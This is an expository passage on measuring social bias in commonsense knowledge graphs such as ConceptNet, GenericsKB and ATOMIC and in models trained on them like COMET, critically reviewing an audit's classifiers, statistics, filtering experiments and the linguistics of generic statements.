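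The researchers masked the word for the group before classifying each statement. Otherwise, a classifier biased against the word "Mexican", like the one Speer tried on restaurant reviews, would have added its own bias to the graph's. With the group masked, the classification of "British people are brilliant" depends almost entirely on the word "brilliant".

The first classifier, VADER, measures sentiment, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant the wording is. It looks up a sentence's words in a list of emotional words and combines their scores into a total between −1 and 1, adjusting for things like negation. The audit counted a total of 0.05 or more as positive and −0.05 or less as negative. A single mildly emotional word is usually enough to reach one of these thresholds.

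The second is a version of BERT that Sheng and colleagues had trained to recognise regard, which is whether a sentence presents a group as well or badly thought of. Two invented sentences show how regard differs from sentiment. "The baker wept at her brother's funeral" has negative sentiment but doesn't make bakers look bad. "People hide their wallets from bakers" expresses low regard for bakers, though none of its words are especially unhappy.

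The audit calls a negative label prejudice and a positive label favouritism. A statement with either label is polarized.

### Computing overgeneralization and disparity

For each target $t$, let $S_t$ be the set of statements that contain it, and let $S_t^-$ and $S_t^+$ be the negative and positive ones among them. The target's overgeneralization scores are simply percentages:

$$O^-(t) = 100 \times \frac{|S_t^-|}{|S_t|}, \qquad O^+(t) = 100 \times \frac{|S_t^+|}{|S_t|}$$

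Disparity is the variance of a quantity across all $m$ targets. The audit computes it for the number of statements and for each overgeneralization score:

$$D_R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t} \big(|S_t| - \overline{|S|}\big)^2, \qquad D_O^{\pm} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t} \big(O^{\pm}(t) - \overline{O^{\pm}}\big)^2$$

The bars denote averages over the targets. Here is an invented graph with three targets:

| Target | Statements | Negative | Positive | $O^-$ | $O^+$ |
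|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baker | 50 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| lawyer | 200 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| nurse | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 15 |

The average number of statements is 90, so $D_R$ is (40² + 110² + 70²)/3 = 6,200. The average negative score is 4, so $D_O^-$ is (2² + 6² + 4²)/3, or about 18.7. The average positive score is 9, and $D_O^+$ is about 20.7. These variances are in squared units. Their square roots show that the targets typically differ from the average by about 79 statements, and by between 4 and 5 percentage points on either score.

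Suppose one of the neutral statements about nurses turns negative. Because there are only 20 statements about nurses, their negative score rises from 0 to 5, and $D_O^-$ falls from 18.7 to 10.9, a drop of two fifths. The measured disparity is lower even though the graph is more negative about nurses and no less negative about any other target. A disparity score is therefore hard to interpret without the averages, and a rarely mentioned target can have a large effect on it.

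### What the audit found

| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| Polarized statements, by sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Polarized statements, by regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Variance in number of statements | 141,538 | 238,277 |
| Variance in positive sentiment | 20.4 | 172 |
| Variance in negative sentiment | 4.03 | 79 |
| Variance in positive regard | 3.74 | 131 |
| Variance in negative regard | 8.74 | 238 |

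GenericsKB's share of polarized statements is eight times ConceptNet's by sentiment and eleven times by regard. Part of the gap is probably due to length, since a ConceptNet triple is often just two words and a relation, while GenericsKB's natural sentences have more room for an emotional word. The gap therefore doesn't show that the people who wrote those sentences were eight or eleven times as prejudiced as ConceptNet's contributors.

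Coverage is very uneven in both resources. ConceptNet has a little over 300 statements per target on average, with a standard deviation of 376. GenericsKB averages about 90 sentences per target, with a standard deviation of 488, and a single target can account for around 6,000 of its 30,000 sentences.

Mehrabi and colleagues also emphasise that polarization scores vary much more between targets in GenericsKB than in ConceptNet, with variances 8 to 35 times as large. But multiplying every score by ten would multiply the variance by a hundred, and GenericsKB's scores are much higher overall. Relative to the average score, its targets seem to differ less from one another than ConceptNet's do.

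Chance also inflates the variance when targets have few sentences. At least one target in GenericsKB has a negative regard score of 100 percent, which is much more likely with three sentences than with three hundred. If every target had ten sentences, and each sentence had the same 20 percent probability of being negative, the variance would be about 160 even if the groups did not differ.

In ConceptNet, professions had the highest average rate of polarized statements as measured by regard, at 13.0 percent. Religion averaged 10.0 percent, gender 5.9 percent and origin 2.2 percent. The low figure for origin may partly reflect the many purely geographic statements in that category.

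Among professions, "CEO" and "teacher" leaned positive, "politician" leaned negative, and "psychologist" scored high in both directions. Kraft and Usbeck's survey, which summarises the audit, also lists nurses and physicians among the favoured professions, and performing artists and, unsurprisingly, prisoners among the disfavoured ones.

The results for religion are more troubling. "Muslim" had a high share of negative statements, "sharia" leaned negative in both collections, and "christian" attracted both positive and negative statements. The choice of target words explains some of this difference, since the Islamic targets include "jihad", which English texts often discuss in connection with war, while the Christian ones include "church" and "Bible". But it does not explain the result for "muslim", which is directly comparable with "christian".

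### Whether people agree with the classifiers

Mehrabi and colleagues checked the labels by asking crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether statements showed favouritism, prejudice or neither. Three workers rated each of 1,000 statements from ConceptNet and more than 500 from GenericsKB.

The workers did not agree very well. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.50 for GenericsKB (conventionally called moderate agreement) and 0.38 for ConceptNet (fair). Some of the disagreement about ConceptNet may come from the stilted template sentences, since it isn't obvious what "lawyer is related to dishonest" means.

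For ConceptNet, 83.1 percent of the sentiment labels and 75.4 percent of the regard labels matched the human labels. For GenericsKB, the figures were 70.3 and 60.9 percent. Mehrabi and colleagues consider this reasonable agreement, but accuracy is a weak test when most statements are neutral. If 95 percent of a graph is neutral, a program that labels everything neutral is 95 percent accurate but detects no prejudice.

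Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of flagged statements that the annotators considered prejudiced. Recall is the share of the statements they considered prejudiced that the classifier flagged. The audit tested a simple list of loaded words for comparison.

| Method | ConceptNet: precision | ConceptNet: recall | GenericsKB: precision | GenericsKB: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
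| Regard | 0.342 | 0.698 | 0.333 | 0.809 |
| Sentiment | 0.531 | 0.264 | 0.541 | 0.432 |
| Word list | 0.470 | 0.105 | 0.539 | 0.276 |

The regard classifier was the most sensitive of the three methods but the least precise. When it flagged a statement as prejudiced, the annotators disagreed with it about two-thirds of the time. VADER and the word list were right about half the time when they flagged a statement, but both missed most of the prejudice in the two collections.

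These figures allow a rough correction of the classifiers' counts. If the regard classifier flags 100 ConceptNet statements as prejudiced, the annotators would agree on about 34. Those 34 are 69.8 percent of all the prejudiced statements, so the true total is about 49. The same calculation for the sentiment classifier gives about 200 prejudiced statements for every 100 flagged. Compared with human judgment, the regard classifier overcounts prejudice in ConceptNet and the sentiment classifier undercounts it, so the two methods are less consistent than their similar overall figures of 3.4 and 4.5 percent suggest.

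The correction may not hold for the whole graph, because the auditors deliberately chose a sample with plenty of each kind of statement. If they used the classifiers' labels to choose it, the precision figures should still apply, but recall is probably lower across the whole graph. In that case, the graph contains more prejudice than the correction suggests.

Favouritism was somewhat easier to detect in GenericsKB, where precision was 0.579 for regard and 0.622 for sentiment. In ConceptNet it was 0.383 and 0.528.

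### Negative links that are not opinions about a group

Mehrabi and colleagues single out "british" as an extreme case of overgeneralization. Many of the phrases behind its negative labels, shown in their appendix, are British English, such as "accident and emergency", "actual bodily harm", "blind man's buff", "barking mad" and "bedevilled". These look like Wiktionary entries that editors had tagged as British usage or spelling. ConceptNet's import program would have turned each tag into a link to "british", and the audit's templates turned the link into a sentence. The classifiers then reacted to words like "emergency" and "harm" rather than to any unpleasant claim about British people.

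The phrases for "female" have a similar problem. They include "corruptess", "admonitrix" and "arbitrageuse", rare words for a woman who corrupts, admonishes or trades on price differences. Defining a corruptess as a female corrupter doesn't imply that women are corrupt. The list also includes "cervical cancer", an ordinary medical association, and some real insults for women, which are a genuine problem.

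Statements can therefore be polarized without being biased. "Firefighters rescue people" is positive and true, and few people would object to it, but the audit would probably count it as favouritism. A biased statement such as "Women belong in the kitchen" contains no emotional word, so VADER would probably label it neutral. Falsehood is separate from both bias and polarity, because "Dutch people live in Portugal" is mostly false but neutral.

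The audit acknowledges that sentiment and regard are proxies and that the labels are noisy. Noise would matter less for comparisons between groups if it affected every group equally. The "british" example suggests that it doesn't, since Wiktionary labels some English words as British usage, but there is much less reason to label English words as Bolivian or Omani.

Later research on stereotypes in text supports the worry about counting associations. *GeniL* (Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 50,000 web sentences in nine languages, each containing a group and an attribute associated with it. Native speakers labelled the sentences in most of the languages, and proficient speakers in India labelled the English ones. On average, only 5.9 percent of the sentences contained a generalisation. "My French friends think I am rude", for example, contains "French" and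 "rude" but makes no claim about the French. *GeniL* also separates sentences that promote a generalisation from those that only mention one, such as "people think the French are very rude". Of the English sentences, 6.0 percent promoted a generalisation and 1.6 percent mentioned one.

These percentages do not apply to GenericsKB, whose makers selected sentences because they generalise. The percentages are more relevant to ConceptNet, because its RelatedTo links are vague. Annotator agreement (kappa) in *GeniL* was 0.87 for English and between 0.44 and 0.71 for the other languages, all higher than the audit's 0.38 for ConceptNet. Whether a sentence generalises about a group may be a clearer question than whether it shows prejudice.

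### The university's headline

Gruet (2022) reported in *'That's Just Common Sense'* that the auditors had found bias in "up to 38.6%" of the "facts" used by AI. The article was written for the University of Southern California, where the auditors worked. A subheading left out "up to" and stated that more than a third of the facts were biased.

One classifier labelled 38.6 percent of the GenericsKB sentences about the chosen targets as positive or negative. All the sentences about those targets make up only about 3 percent of GenericsKB-Best. The 11,000 labelled positive or negative are about 1.1 percent of the whole set, and they include compliments and classifier errors. The same classifier's figure for ConceptNet, which Gruet describes as the more widely used of the two, was 3.4 percent.

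The article also blurs the difference between a graph and a model trained on it. It lists the association of Muslims with terrorism, Mexicans with poverty and policemen with death among the results for the databases, but in the audit these examples are output from the model COMET. Gruet reports that women are seen more negatively than men, whereas Kraft and Usbeck read the same audit as finding no significant difference for gender. The article also lists British people as a group that suffers discrimination.

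### Whether "lawyers are dishonest" is about all lawyers

Mehrabi and colleagues call a statement like "lawyers are dishonest" an overgeneralization because, they argue, it implies that *all* lawyers are dishonest.

Most linguists and philosophers would disagree with that as an account of the sentence's literal meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* explains that generics are not equivalent to sentences with "all", "most" or "some". The truth of a generic doesn't depend only on how many members of the group have the property. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about 1 percent of ticks do, but reject "humans are right-handed" although more than 90 percent are. They also accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female", even though every duck that lays eggs is female.

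*Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2024) estimated what generics express in practice. The researchers put "all", "most" or "some" in front of each generic and measured which word made the rest of the sentence most probable according to a language model. "All" and "most" were each the best fit for about 40 percent of sentences, and "some" for nearly 20 percent. The share of "some" sentences was similar among 570,000 generics from GenericsKB. The method measures a model's predictions, so it is indirect evidence about meaning, but it suggests that the auditors' reading suits a large minority of generics and is too strong for the rest.

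Their reading is closer to how people react to generics. In experiments, participants who read that an invented animal called a lorch has purple feathers assumed that nearly all lorches do, but they also accepted the sentence as true when only 10 or 30 percent of lorches had them. People therefore need little evidence to assert a generic, but infer a great deal when they hear one. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues describe related findings about striking or dangerous properties, where people seem to go from "some" to "most" and even to "all". Dishonesty in a lawyer is such a property, so a few notorious cases could be enough to make the generic sound true, and a listener could then become suspicious of the whole profession.

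This asymmetry also makes generics difficult to correct, because one honest lawyer does not refute "lawyers are dishonest". Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022) found in *Penguins Don't Fly* that commonsense collections rarely list exceptions to their generalisations, even for uncontroversial ones such as "birds can fly". A program that retrieves "lawyers are dishonest" from such a collection is unlikely to find an entry about honest lawyers.

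The psychologists Bian and Cimpian apply the distinction between generic and statistical beliefs to the claim that stereotypes are largely accurate. Someone can hold an accurate statistical belief about roughly how many lawyers have faced disciplinary action and still be wrong to hold the generic belief that dishonesty is characteristic of lawyers.

None of this affects the audit's numbers, because its formula measures a statement's polarity regardless of how general the statement is. GenericsKB includes sentences that start with "some" or "most", and VADER would label "Some lawyers are dishonest" as negative with or without the "some". GenericsKB records the opening quantifier of each sentence, so auditors could have treated these cases separately. They would have needed some care, since Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues point out entries such as "Some aardvarks dig holes", where "most"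 or "all" would be more natural.

Language models can also misread generics. Ralethe and Buys (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Augmentation for Mitigating Generic Overgeneralization in Multilingual Language Models*, use "overgeneralization" in its usual linguistic sense, for treating a sentence like "lions have manes" as a claim about every lion. They report that giving models knowledge from ConceptNet reduced this error by 45 to 52 percent for properties that only a minority of a kind has. The result held in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. Although ConceptNet is full of blunt generalisations, it can evidently make a model more careful about some of them. This may not be true for generalisations about social groups.

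### Comparing groups on opposite attributes

Even a perfect count of negative statements could mislead, because some groups may attract more opinions of every kind. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an equivalent problem in tests of language models. A common test compares the probabilities a model assigns to "Boys are good at math" and "Girls are good at math". A Llama 3.1 model assigned "are good at math" a higher probability after "Girls", by 0.33 on a logarithmic scale, but it also assigned "are bad at math" a higher probability after "Girls", by 0.48. The first difference alone is therefore not enough to show a bias in favour of girls.

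They found contradictions of this kind for 17 to 30 percent of the stereotypes they tested, across several models and four languages. To correct for this, they subtract one comparison from the other. In the example, this gives −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15, so relative to girls, the model associates boys slightly more with being good at maths than with being bad at it.

The audit's scores would allow a similar calculation, though neither team has tried it. In the invented graph above, lawyers score 8 points higher than bakers on negative statements and 4 points lower on positive ones. Subtracting the positive gap from the negative gap gives 12, which suggests that the graph presents lawyers less favourably. If the graph also included psychologists, with a negative score of 10 and a positive score of 16, they would have the same negative score as lawyers. But they would be 8 points above bakers on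 both scores, so the difference would be zero. The graph would contain more opinions about psychologists than about bakers, without presenting psychologists less favourably overall. Reporting only the negative score would make psychologists and lawyers look equally disfavoured.

### Audits in other languages and cultures

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the audit on a later version of ConceptNet or extended it to the graph's other languages. Extending it is difficult partly because the standard version of VADER uses an English word list and the audit's targets are also in English. Kraft and Usbeck's survey of 18 papers on social bias in knowledge graphs listed the audit as the only one to measure the polarity of a graph's statements. Researchers have mostly turned to the related question of whose common sense the collections and models contain.

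*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (2024) describes an experiment in which language models had to guess which country a sentence from GenericsKB-Best was about. The researchers chose the sentences as universal truths, so a fair model should have shown no preference. The models chose the United States significantly more often than other countries, and Kenya least often. The researchers attribute this to how often each country appears in the models' training text. The sentences could also have contributed, since most of GenericsKB comes from American university websites and some of its general truths may be recognisably American. The experiment cannot test whether the collection is culturally neutral, because its design assumes that it is.

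*GD-COMET* (2023) makes the same complaint about English language models, which it says have a largely North American perspective, and lists several collections of culture-specific knowledge. *Common to Whom?* (2026) examines regional differences within India and cites CultureBank, which catalogues the practices of more than 120 cultural groups. Such collections could correct a narrow view of the world, but they may increase the risk of stereotyping, because an entry about what people of some nationality eat or believe is a generic about a social group and may not be true of most members.

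*mCSQA* (2024) used ConceptNet, including its entries in languages other than English, to create commonsense questions in several languages. People checked the questions, and the answers were settled by majority vote so that they would not depend too much on one person's background. Voting is good at removing eccentric entries but much less effective against stereotypes, because a stereotype is often something most of the voters have heard and many believe.

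Researchers now have better materials for an audit than Mehrabi and colleagues did. *SHADES* (2025), from which Stepanova and colleagues drew their examples, contains more than 300 stereotypes from 37 regions, translated into 16 languages. An auditor could search each language's part of ConceptNet for these stereotypes, then ask native speakers whether the matching triples promote the stereotype, mention it or mean something else. This would be slower than running a sentiment classifier, but it would detect stereotypes that contain no emotional words and would not count "accident and emergency" as a negative statement about British people.

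## COMET and a story generator: what models trained on ConceptNet repeat

Mehrabi and colleagues also tested two language models that other researchers had trained on ConceptNet. Both produced many positive and negative statements about social groups. The sentiment classifier labeled statements from one of them, COMET, as positive or negative about eight times as often as statements from ConceptNet. Mehrabi and colleagues did not test the same models without ConceptNet training, so these results don't show that the models learned the statements from the graph. When they retrained COMET without the polarized triples, the classifier scores barely changed, so most of the polarity probably had other causes.

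### How COMET completes a triple

COMET writes triples instead of looking them up. Given the subject "take a nap" and the relation Causes, it might produce the object "have energy". To build it, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, took GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, and continued its training on triples from a graph. They wrote the relations as ordinary words, so that IsA became "is a", and adjusted the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

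$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{object}} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is a word of the object and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, including the subject and relation, so COMET learns to predict only the object.

COMET may not have been trained on the lawyer triple. Its ConceptNet version used only 100,000 training triples, covering 34 relations, which Li and colleagues had taken from the Open Mind Common Sense entries and published in 2016. This training set does not include the dictionary entries behind many of the audit's odd results, such as the links to "british", but it predates the filtering of volunteers' entries in ConceptNet 5.5.5.

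Human judges accepted 91.7 percent of COMET's completions on a test set from the same source as its training data, and 59 percent of its completions were triples absent from that data. Some of the new triples evidently came from GPT's earlier training. The only training triple about mangoes links them to salsa, yet COMET completed "mango is a" with "fruit". Bosselut and colleagues also trained a version on the triples alone, which completed the phrase with "spice". COMET could have acquired a stereotype about a nationality from GPT in the same way, with no such triple in its training set.

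COMET is now mainly of historical interest. *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) trained newer language models on a graph that includes only 172,000 of ConceptNet's 3.4 million English triples. *kogito* (Ismayilzada and Bosselut, 2022) packaged these models in a software toolkit and listed uses for such models, including sarcastic replies and story plots. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-3 instead of crowd workers to write the graph. *NovaCOMET* (2023) replaced the fixed list of relations with an open format. Today a developer would more likely ask a general-purpose language model directly.

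### COMET's statements about groups

Mehrabi and colleagues combined each of their 329 targets with each of the 34 relations and collected COMET's ten highest-ranked completions for each pair, which produced about 112,000 statements. They masked the targets and applied the same two classifiers as in the audit. The statements included (economist, HasProperty, sexist) and a triple associating Filipinos with terrorism.

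The table gives the average share of statements per target that the classifiers labelled positive or negative.

| Targets | ConceptNet, sentiment | COMET, sentiment | ConceptNet, regard | COMET, regard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2.3% | 35.5% | 2.2% | 20.4% |
| Religion | 4.4% | 41.4% | 10.0% | 31.2% |
| Gender | 4.5% | 40.8% | 5.9% | 23.9% |
| Profession | 9.2% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 21.1% |
| All | 5.1% | 37.4% | 4.0% | 21.8% |

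Religion has the highest rate in COMET by both measures. Most of its polarized statements are unfavourable, with negative regard averaging about 25 percent. The share of statements with neutral regard also varies between targets within a category, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points for religion and 6 for origin.

However, the pattern in COMET differs from the one in ConceptNet. Measured by sentiment, professions in ConceptNet are four times as polarized as words for places and peoples, but in COMET the two categories are almost equally polarized. Measured by regard, professions rank first in ConceptNet and third in COMET. If COMET were mainly repeating the graph, the categories should have kept roughly the same order. The comparison is imperfect because the ConceptNet figures include the dictionary entries that COMET never used.

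Some of the figures should be read with caution. The classifiers were less reliable on COMET's output than on ConceptNet's triples, especially for sentiment, where 59.2 percent of the labels matched human judgments for COMET and 83.1 percent for ConceptNet. The overall figure of 4.0 percent for ConceptNet is also inconsistent with the four category averages above it, which imply about 7 percent.

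It is similarly unclear whether disparity between groups is greater in COMET or in ConceptNet, because the published sentiment variances for ConceptNet are inconsistent. The variance in the neutral share is given as 33.4 for COMET and 82.4 for ConceptNet, which would mean less disparity in COMET. But ConceptNet's variances for positive and negative sentiment, 20.4 and 4.03, allow at most about 43 for the neutral share. Targets with no triples may have inflated the 82.4 figure.

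### The story generator

The second model continues a story from its first sentence. In *A Knowledge-Enhanced Pretraining Model for Commonsense Story Generation*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2020) started with a small version of GPT-2. They trained it on 600,000 sentences made from ConceptNet and 574,267 from ATOMIC, a graph about everyday events, and then on 88,344 five-sentence stories. Their ConceptNet triples also came from Open Mind Common Sense.

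Mehrabi and colleagues wrote 30 templates for opening sentences, such as "People are discussing about people from XYZ", and filled in the targets. About 3,000 prompts yielded 12,000 sentences. The share of sentences with negative sentiment ranged from 0 to 60 percent across religious targets, and the results for origin also varied widely. In a story about Hindus, the narrator tries to convince people that Hinduism is wrong and ends up fighting with a friend. A story about people from Germany praises their skills.

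The extremes come from very little text, on average about nine prompts and 36 sentences per target, so one story with four unhappy sentences could raise a target's negative share by 11 percentage points. Many of the openings also invite an opinion about the group, and the plot of a short story usually requires something to go wrong.

Guan and colleagues had already built a version of the story generator with the same design, trained on the same stories but not on the two graphs. Its stories contained an average of 13.95 pairs of concepts that the graphs link, compared with 18.48 for the full model, so training on the graphs did affect what the stories were about. Mehrabi and colleagues reported results only for the full model. Running the 3,000 prompts through both models would have shown whether training on the graphs also made the stories more hostile to particular groups.

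Guan and colleagues may also have introduced gender bias themselves when they prepared the training data. ATOMIC describes events with the neutral placeholders PersonX and PersonY, as in "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment". They replaced PersonX with their marker for male names and PersonY with their marker for female names, so every event in which PersonX does something to PersonY became one in which a man does something to a woman. Prompts that name a whole group are unlikely to reveal any resulting bias in the model.

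### Why COMET's output is more polarized than ConceptNet

Measured by sentiment, 37.4 percent of COMET's statements are polarized, compared with 4.5 percent of ConceptNet's. Very little of this gap comes from how the results were averaged. ConceptNet's figure weights every triple equally, so the most frequently mentioned targets dominate it, whereas COMET produced the same number of statements for each target. Averaging ConceptNet's results by target raises its figure only to 5.1 percent.

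The mix of relations probably explains much more. According to Hwang and colleagues, about 90 percent of ConceptNet's English triples are taxonomic or lexical, with relations such as IsA, Synonym and RelatedTo. These often link one bland word to another. COMET's statements give equal weight to all 34 relations, including Causes and Desires, which leave more room for emotional words.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose four lexical relations account for 90 percent of a graph's triples, and 2 percent of those triples are polarized. The other thirty relations account for the remaining 10 percent, and 30 percent of those triples are polarized. Overall, 4.8 percent of the graph's triples are polarized, but a sample with the same number of triples from each relation would be about 27 percent polarized.

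The wording of the relations could add to this. If CausesDesire became "causes desire", the word "desire" might make VADER, the sentiment classifier, label a sentence positive regardless of the completion. A single relation accounts for about 3 percent of COMET's statements.

COMET also had to complete triples that no volunteer would have thought of writing. For example, the procedure required ten answers to what each nationality causes, though it is hard to think of any. Crowd workers accepted only 55.8 percent of a sample of COMET's statements about the targets as valid common sense, and 41.0 percent of those about places and peoples. That is far below the 91.7 percent that Bosselut and colleagues reported for ordinary test triples. Asking for ten completions probably lowered the acceptance rate. In their experiments with ATOMIC, raters accepted 77.5 percent of completions when COMET gave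 one answer but 56.5 percent when it gave ten.

Neither explanation accounts for the specific associations COMET wrote, such as the one between Filipinos and terrorism. GPT's earlier training is a plausible source. Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) found in *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models* that a large language model can write plausible triples after training on very few. They trained T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, on three examples for each of 23 relations, and human raters accepted 75.7 percent of its completions. Training on the full graph of more than a million triples raised this only to 86.4 percent. The layers that researchers think store most of a model's knowledge hardly changed during the three-example training. Da and colleagues concluded that graph training mainly teaches a model to express knowledge it gained in earlier training.

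This conclusion may be less true of COMET, which was built on GPT, a much smaller model. Even GPT-2 XL, which is far larger than GPT, reached only 40.1 percent with three examples per relation, compared with 72.5 percent after full training. A small model may depend more on the graph for its facts, and perhaps for its stereotypes too.

*Where Does Bias in Common Sense Knowledge Models Come From?* comes closer to separating the graph's bias from the base model's. It trained versions of COMET from three language models and two graphs, and measured sentiment and regard in the output. The larger models were more nuanced in their biases but more biased in some categories, so the choice of base model affects the result. But the experiment did not measure how biased each base model was before it was trained on a graph. *Im not Racist but* (2023) adapts the audit's measures of overgeneralization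 and disparity to the internal knowledge of language models, which is roughly the baseline the COMET experiment lacked.

Some further checks would have been fairly easy:

- Searching COMET's 100,000 training triples for its most offensive completions would show which ones it had simply copied. Scoring the same triples with equal weight for each relation would show how much of the 37 percent comes from the mix of relations.
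- A few neutral examples of each relation would teach the base model the format without telling it anything about social groups. Its completions could then serve as the baseline. This would work better with a large model than with GPT, for the reason above.
- The version of COMET without GPT's earlier training could reveal which associations the triples are enough to produce by themselves.

### Retraining COMET without polarized triples

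Mehrabi and colleagues ran one experiment that changed the graph and kept the base model the same, which is the closest their paper comes to a causal test. They passed COMET's training data through both classifiers, kept only the triples labelled neutral, and retrained COMET.

Filtering hardly changed the classifier scores. The neutral share of COMET's statements rose from 62.6 to 63.2 percent by sentiment and from 78.2 to 78.6 percent by regard, so the filter eliminated fewer than one in fifty of the polarized statements. The test also favored the filtered version, because the same classifiers selected the triples to remove and scored the results.

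Disparity fell slightly overall. The variance in the neutral share fell from 33.4 to 32.3 measured by sentiment and from 63.2 to 56.7 measured by regard. But among the religious targets, the variance by sentiment rose from 69.0 to 104.3. There are only about a dozen of these targets, so a few large changes could explain the increase.

Crowd workers saw a larger improvement. They judged whether each completion for three relations (CapableOf, Causes and HasProperty) was neutral and whether it was valid common sense.

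| Targets | Neutral, original | Neutral, filtered | Valid, original | Valid, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 55.7% | 60.2% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Religion | 43.5% | 51.8% | 55.5% | 45.4% |
| Gender | 56.4% | 58.9% | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| Profession | 57.0% | 62.2% | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| All | 55.8% | 60.5% | 55.8% | 49.9% |

#### Why the classifier scores moved so little

The filter was broad, but it affected only the triples. COMET kept GPT's associations and still had to give ten completions for every relation. Many neutral triples with relations like Causes also remained, so the model could still learn to complete such a relation with a consequence and produce an unpleasant one based on GPT's associations.

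The polarized triples may also have been a small part of the training data. If they were as common there as in the audited part of ConceptNet, the two classifiers would have flagged at most 8 percent of it. The actual share could be higher, since the training set has none of Wiktionary's entries.

The human ratings suggest that the polarized triples had some influence. They may show a larger effect because the workers saw only the top three completions for relations suited to judgments about people. Part of the improvement could also come from meaningless statements, which are neither flattering nor insulting. That might apply to places and peoples, where validity fell by 11 percentage points, but it can't explain the result for professions, where neutrality rose by 5 points and validity did not fall.

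The results are reasonable evidence that ConceptNet contributed to COMET's bias, though much less than the raw comparison with the graph suggests. Several training runs of each version would strengthen this evidence, because chance differences between runs could easily be as large as half a percentage point.

#### Why the filter discards valid knowledge

Mehrabi and colleagues describe the loss of validity as a trade-off, but it may be avoidable, because the filter removed many triples that had nothing to do with prejudice. One of COMET's original training triples states that a doctor can save a person's life. VADER would probably have labelled it positive, and the filter would then have removed it. The filter would probably also have removed a triple like (cross street, Causes, accident). A good part of common sense concerns danger, illness, help and pleasure, which are hard to describe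 without emotional words. The filter would also have kept any stereotype expressed in neutral words.

Having less training data is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop. When Bosselut and colleagues trained COMET on half of ATOMIC, its score for overlap with human answers fell only from 14.34 to 13.97. ATOMIC is a much larger training set, so the comparison is rough, but which triples were removed probably mattered more than how many. Retraining COMET after removing the same number of triples at random would settle this, but it wouldn't explain why there was no drop for professions.

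### More selective filters

A year before the audit, Hwang and colleagues were more careful when they added ConceptNet triples to their own graph. They dropped relations that were too vague or merely lexical, including RelatedTo. Dropping RelatedTo would have removed (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest). For HasProperty, CapableOf and MotivatedByGoal, they had crowd workers check every triple and remove those that were invalid or described people in a prejudiced way.

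Accuracy improved, with human raters accepting 93.9 percent of the resulting CapableOf triples, up from 84.4 percent in ConceptNet, and 93.9 percent of the HasProperty triples, up from 86.3 percent. However, Hwang and colleagues did not measure whether the check reduced bias in the models they trained. The check also left out UsedFor, the relation in the audit's example about churches and brainwashing.

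Checking every triple in a large graph by hand is expensive, so West and colleagues collected human judgments on 10,000 triples and trained a classifier to predict which of the others people would accept. The strictest filter kept only 38 percent of the 6.5 million triples that GPT-3 had written. The share of triples that people accepted rose from 78.5 to 96.4 percent, and the share of accepted completions from a model trained on the graph rose from 78.4 to 87.5 percent. A filter can therefore discard most of a graph and still improve the model, if it raises the share of triples that people accept.

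That filter was not designed to remove bias. West and colleagues argued that their graph carried little risk because it describes anonymous people in simple situations. They inspected 100 examples and found nothing seriously harmful apart from one with adult content. A sample that small can't rule out that, say, 2 percent of the triples are harmful, which would be about 130,000. The same method could probably help with stereotypes if the human judges were asked whether a triple generalises unfairly about a group. Such a classifier would have no basis for rejecting the triple about the doctor.

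Developers can also change the model after training. *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing* (2024) presents a benchmark for methods that edit individual biased associations about gender, race and religion. The benchmark measures whether an edit reduces the bias, whether it also applies to paraphrases, and whether the model keeps unrelated commonsense knowledge about the same groups. The last test would also be useful for filters. In the COMET experiment, it could have distinguished lost facts about a nationality from lost stereotypes.

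## ATOMIC: crowd judgments about people and the models trained on them

ATOMIC is a graph of crowd workers' judgments about people, but its triples rarely name a social group. The workers read short events, such as "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee", and wrote what PersonX probably wanted, felt and was like. Researchers later turned these events into multiple-choice questions. A model trained on the questions was slightly more likely to accept descriptions containing words like "violent" for women with typically black names than for women with typically white names. That difference probably comes from the underlying language model, not from ATOMIC.

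### How crowd workers wrote ATOMIC

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) built *ATOMIC* from 24,313 common event phrases found in stories, blogs, books and Wiktionary's idioms, replacing words for people with placeholders such as PersonX. Up to three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers then answered questions about each event in their own words, giving up to four answers per question. Six of the nine relations concern PersonX: the intention behind the event, what PersonX had to do first, its effect on PersonX, what PersonX feels and wants afterwards, and what PersonX is like. The other three cover the effects on other people and what they feel and want.

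The workers earned more than $12 an hour, and their answers became 877,108 triples. Of these, 143,176 describe PersonX's character. Sap and colleagues found that ConceptNet's overlap with ATOMIC was 0 percent for character and at most 7 percent for any other relation.

Each of these questions can have several reasonable answers, so the researchers did not expect workers to give the same ones. They asked other workers whether the answers for 100 events were valid. These workers accepted 86.2 percent of the answers overall and 95.2 percent of those about PersonX's feelings, but only 78.4 percent of those about character, the lowest figure for any relation.

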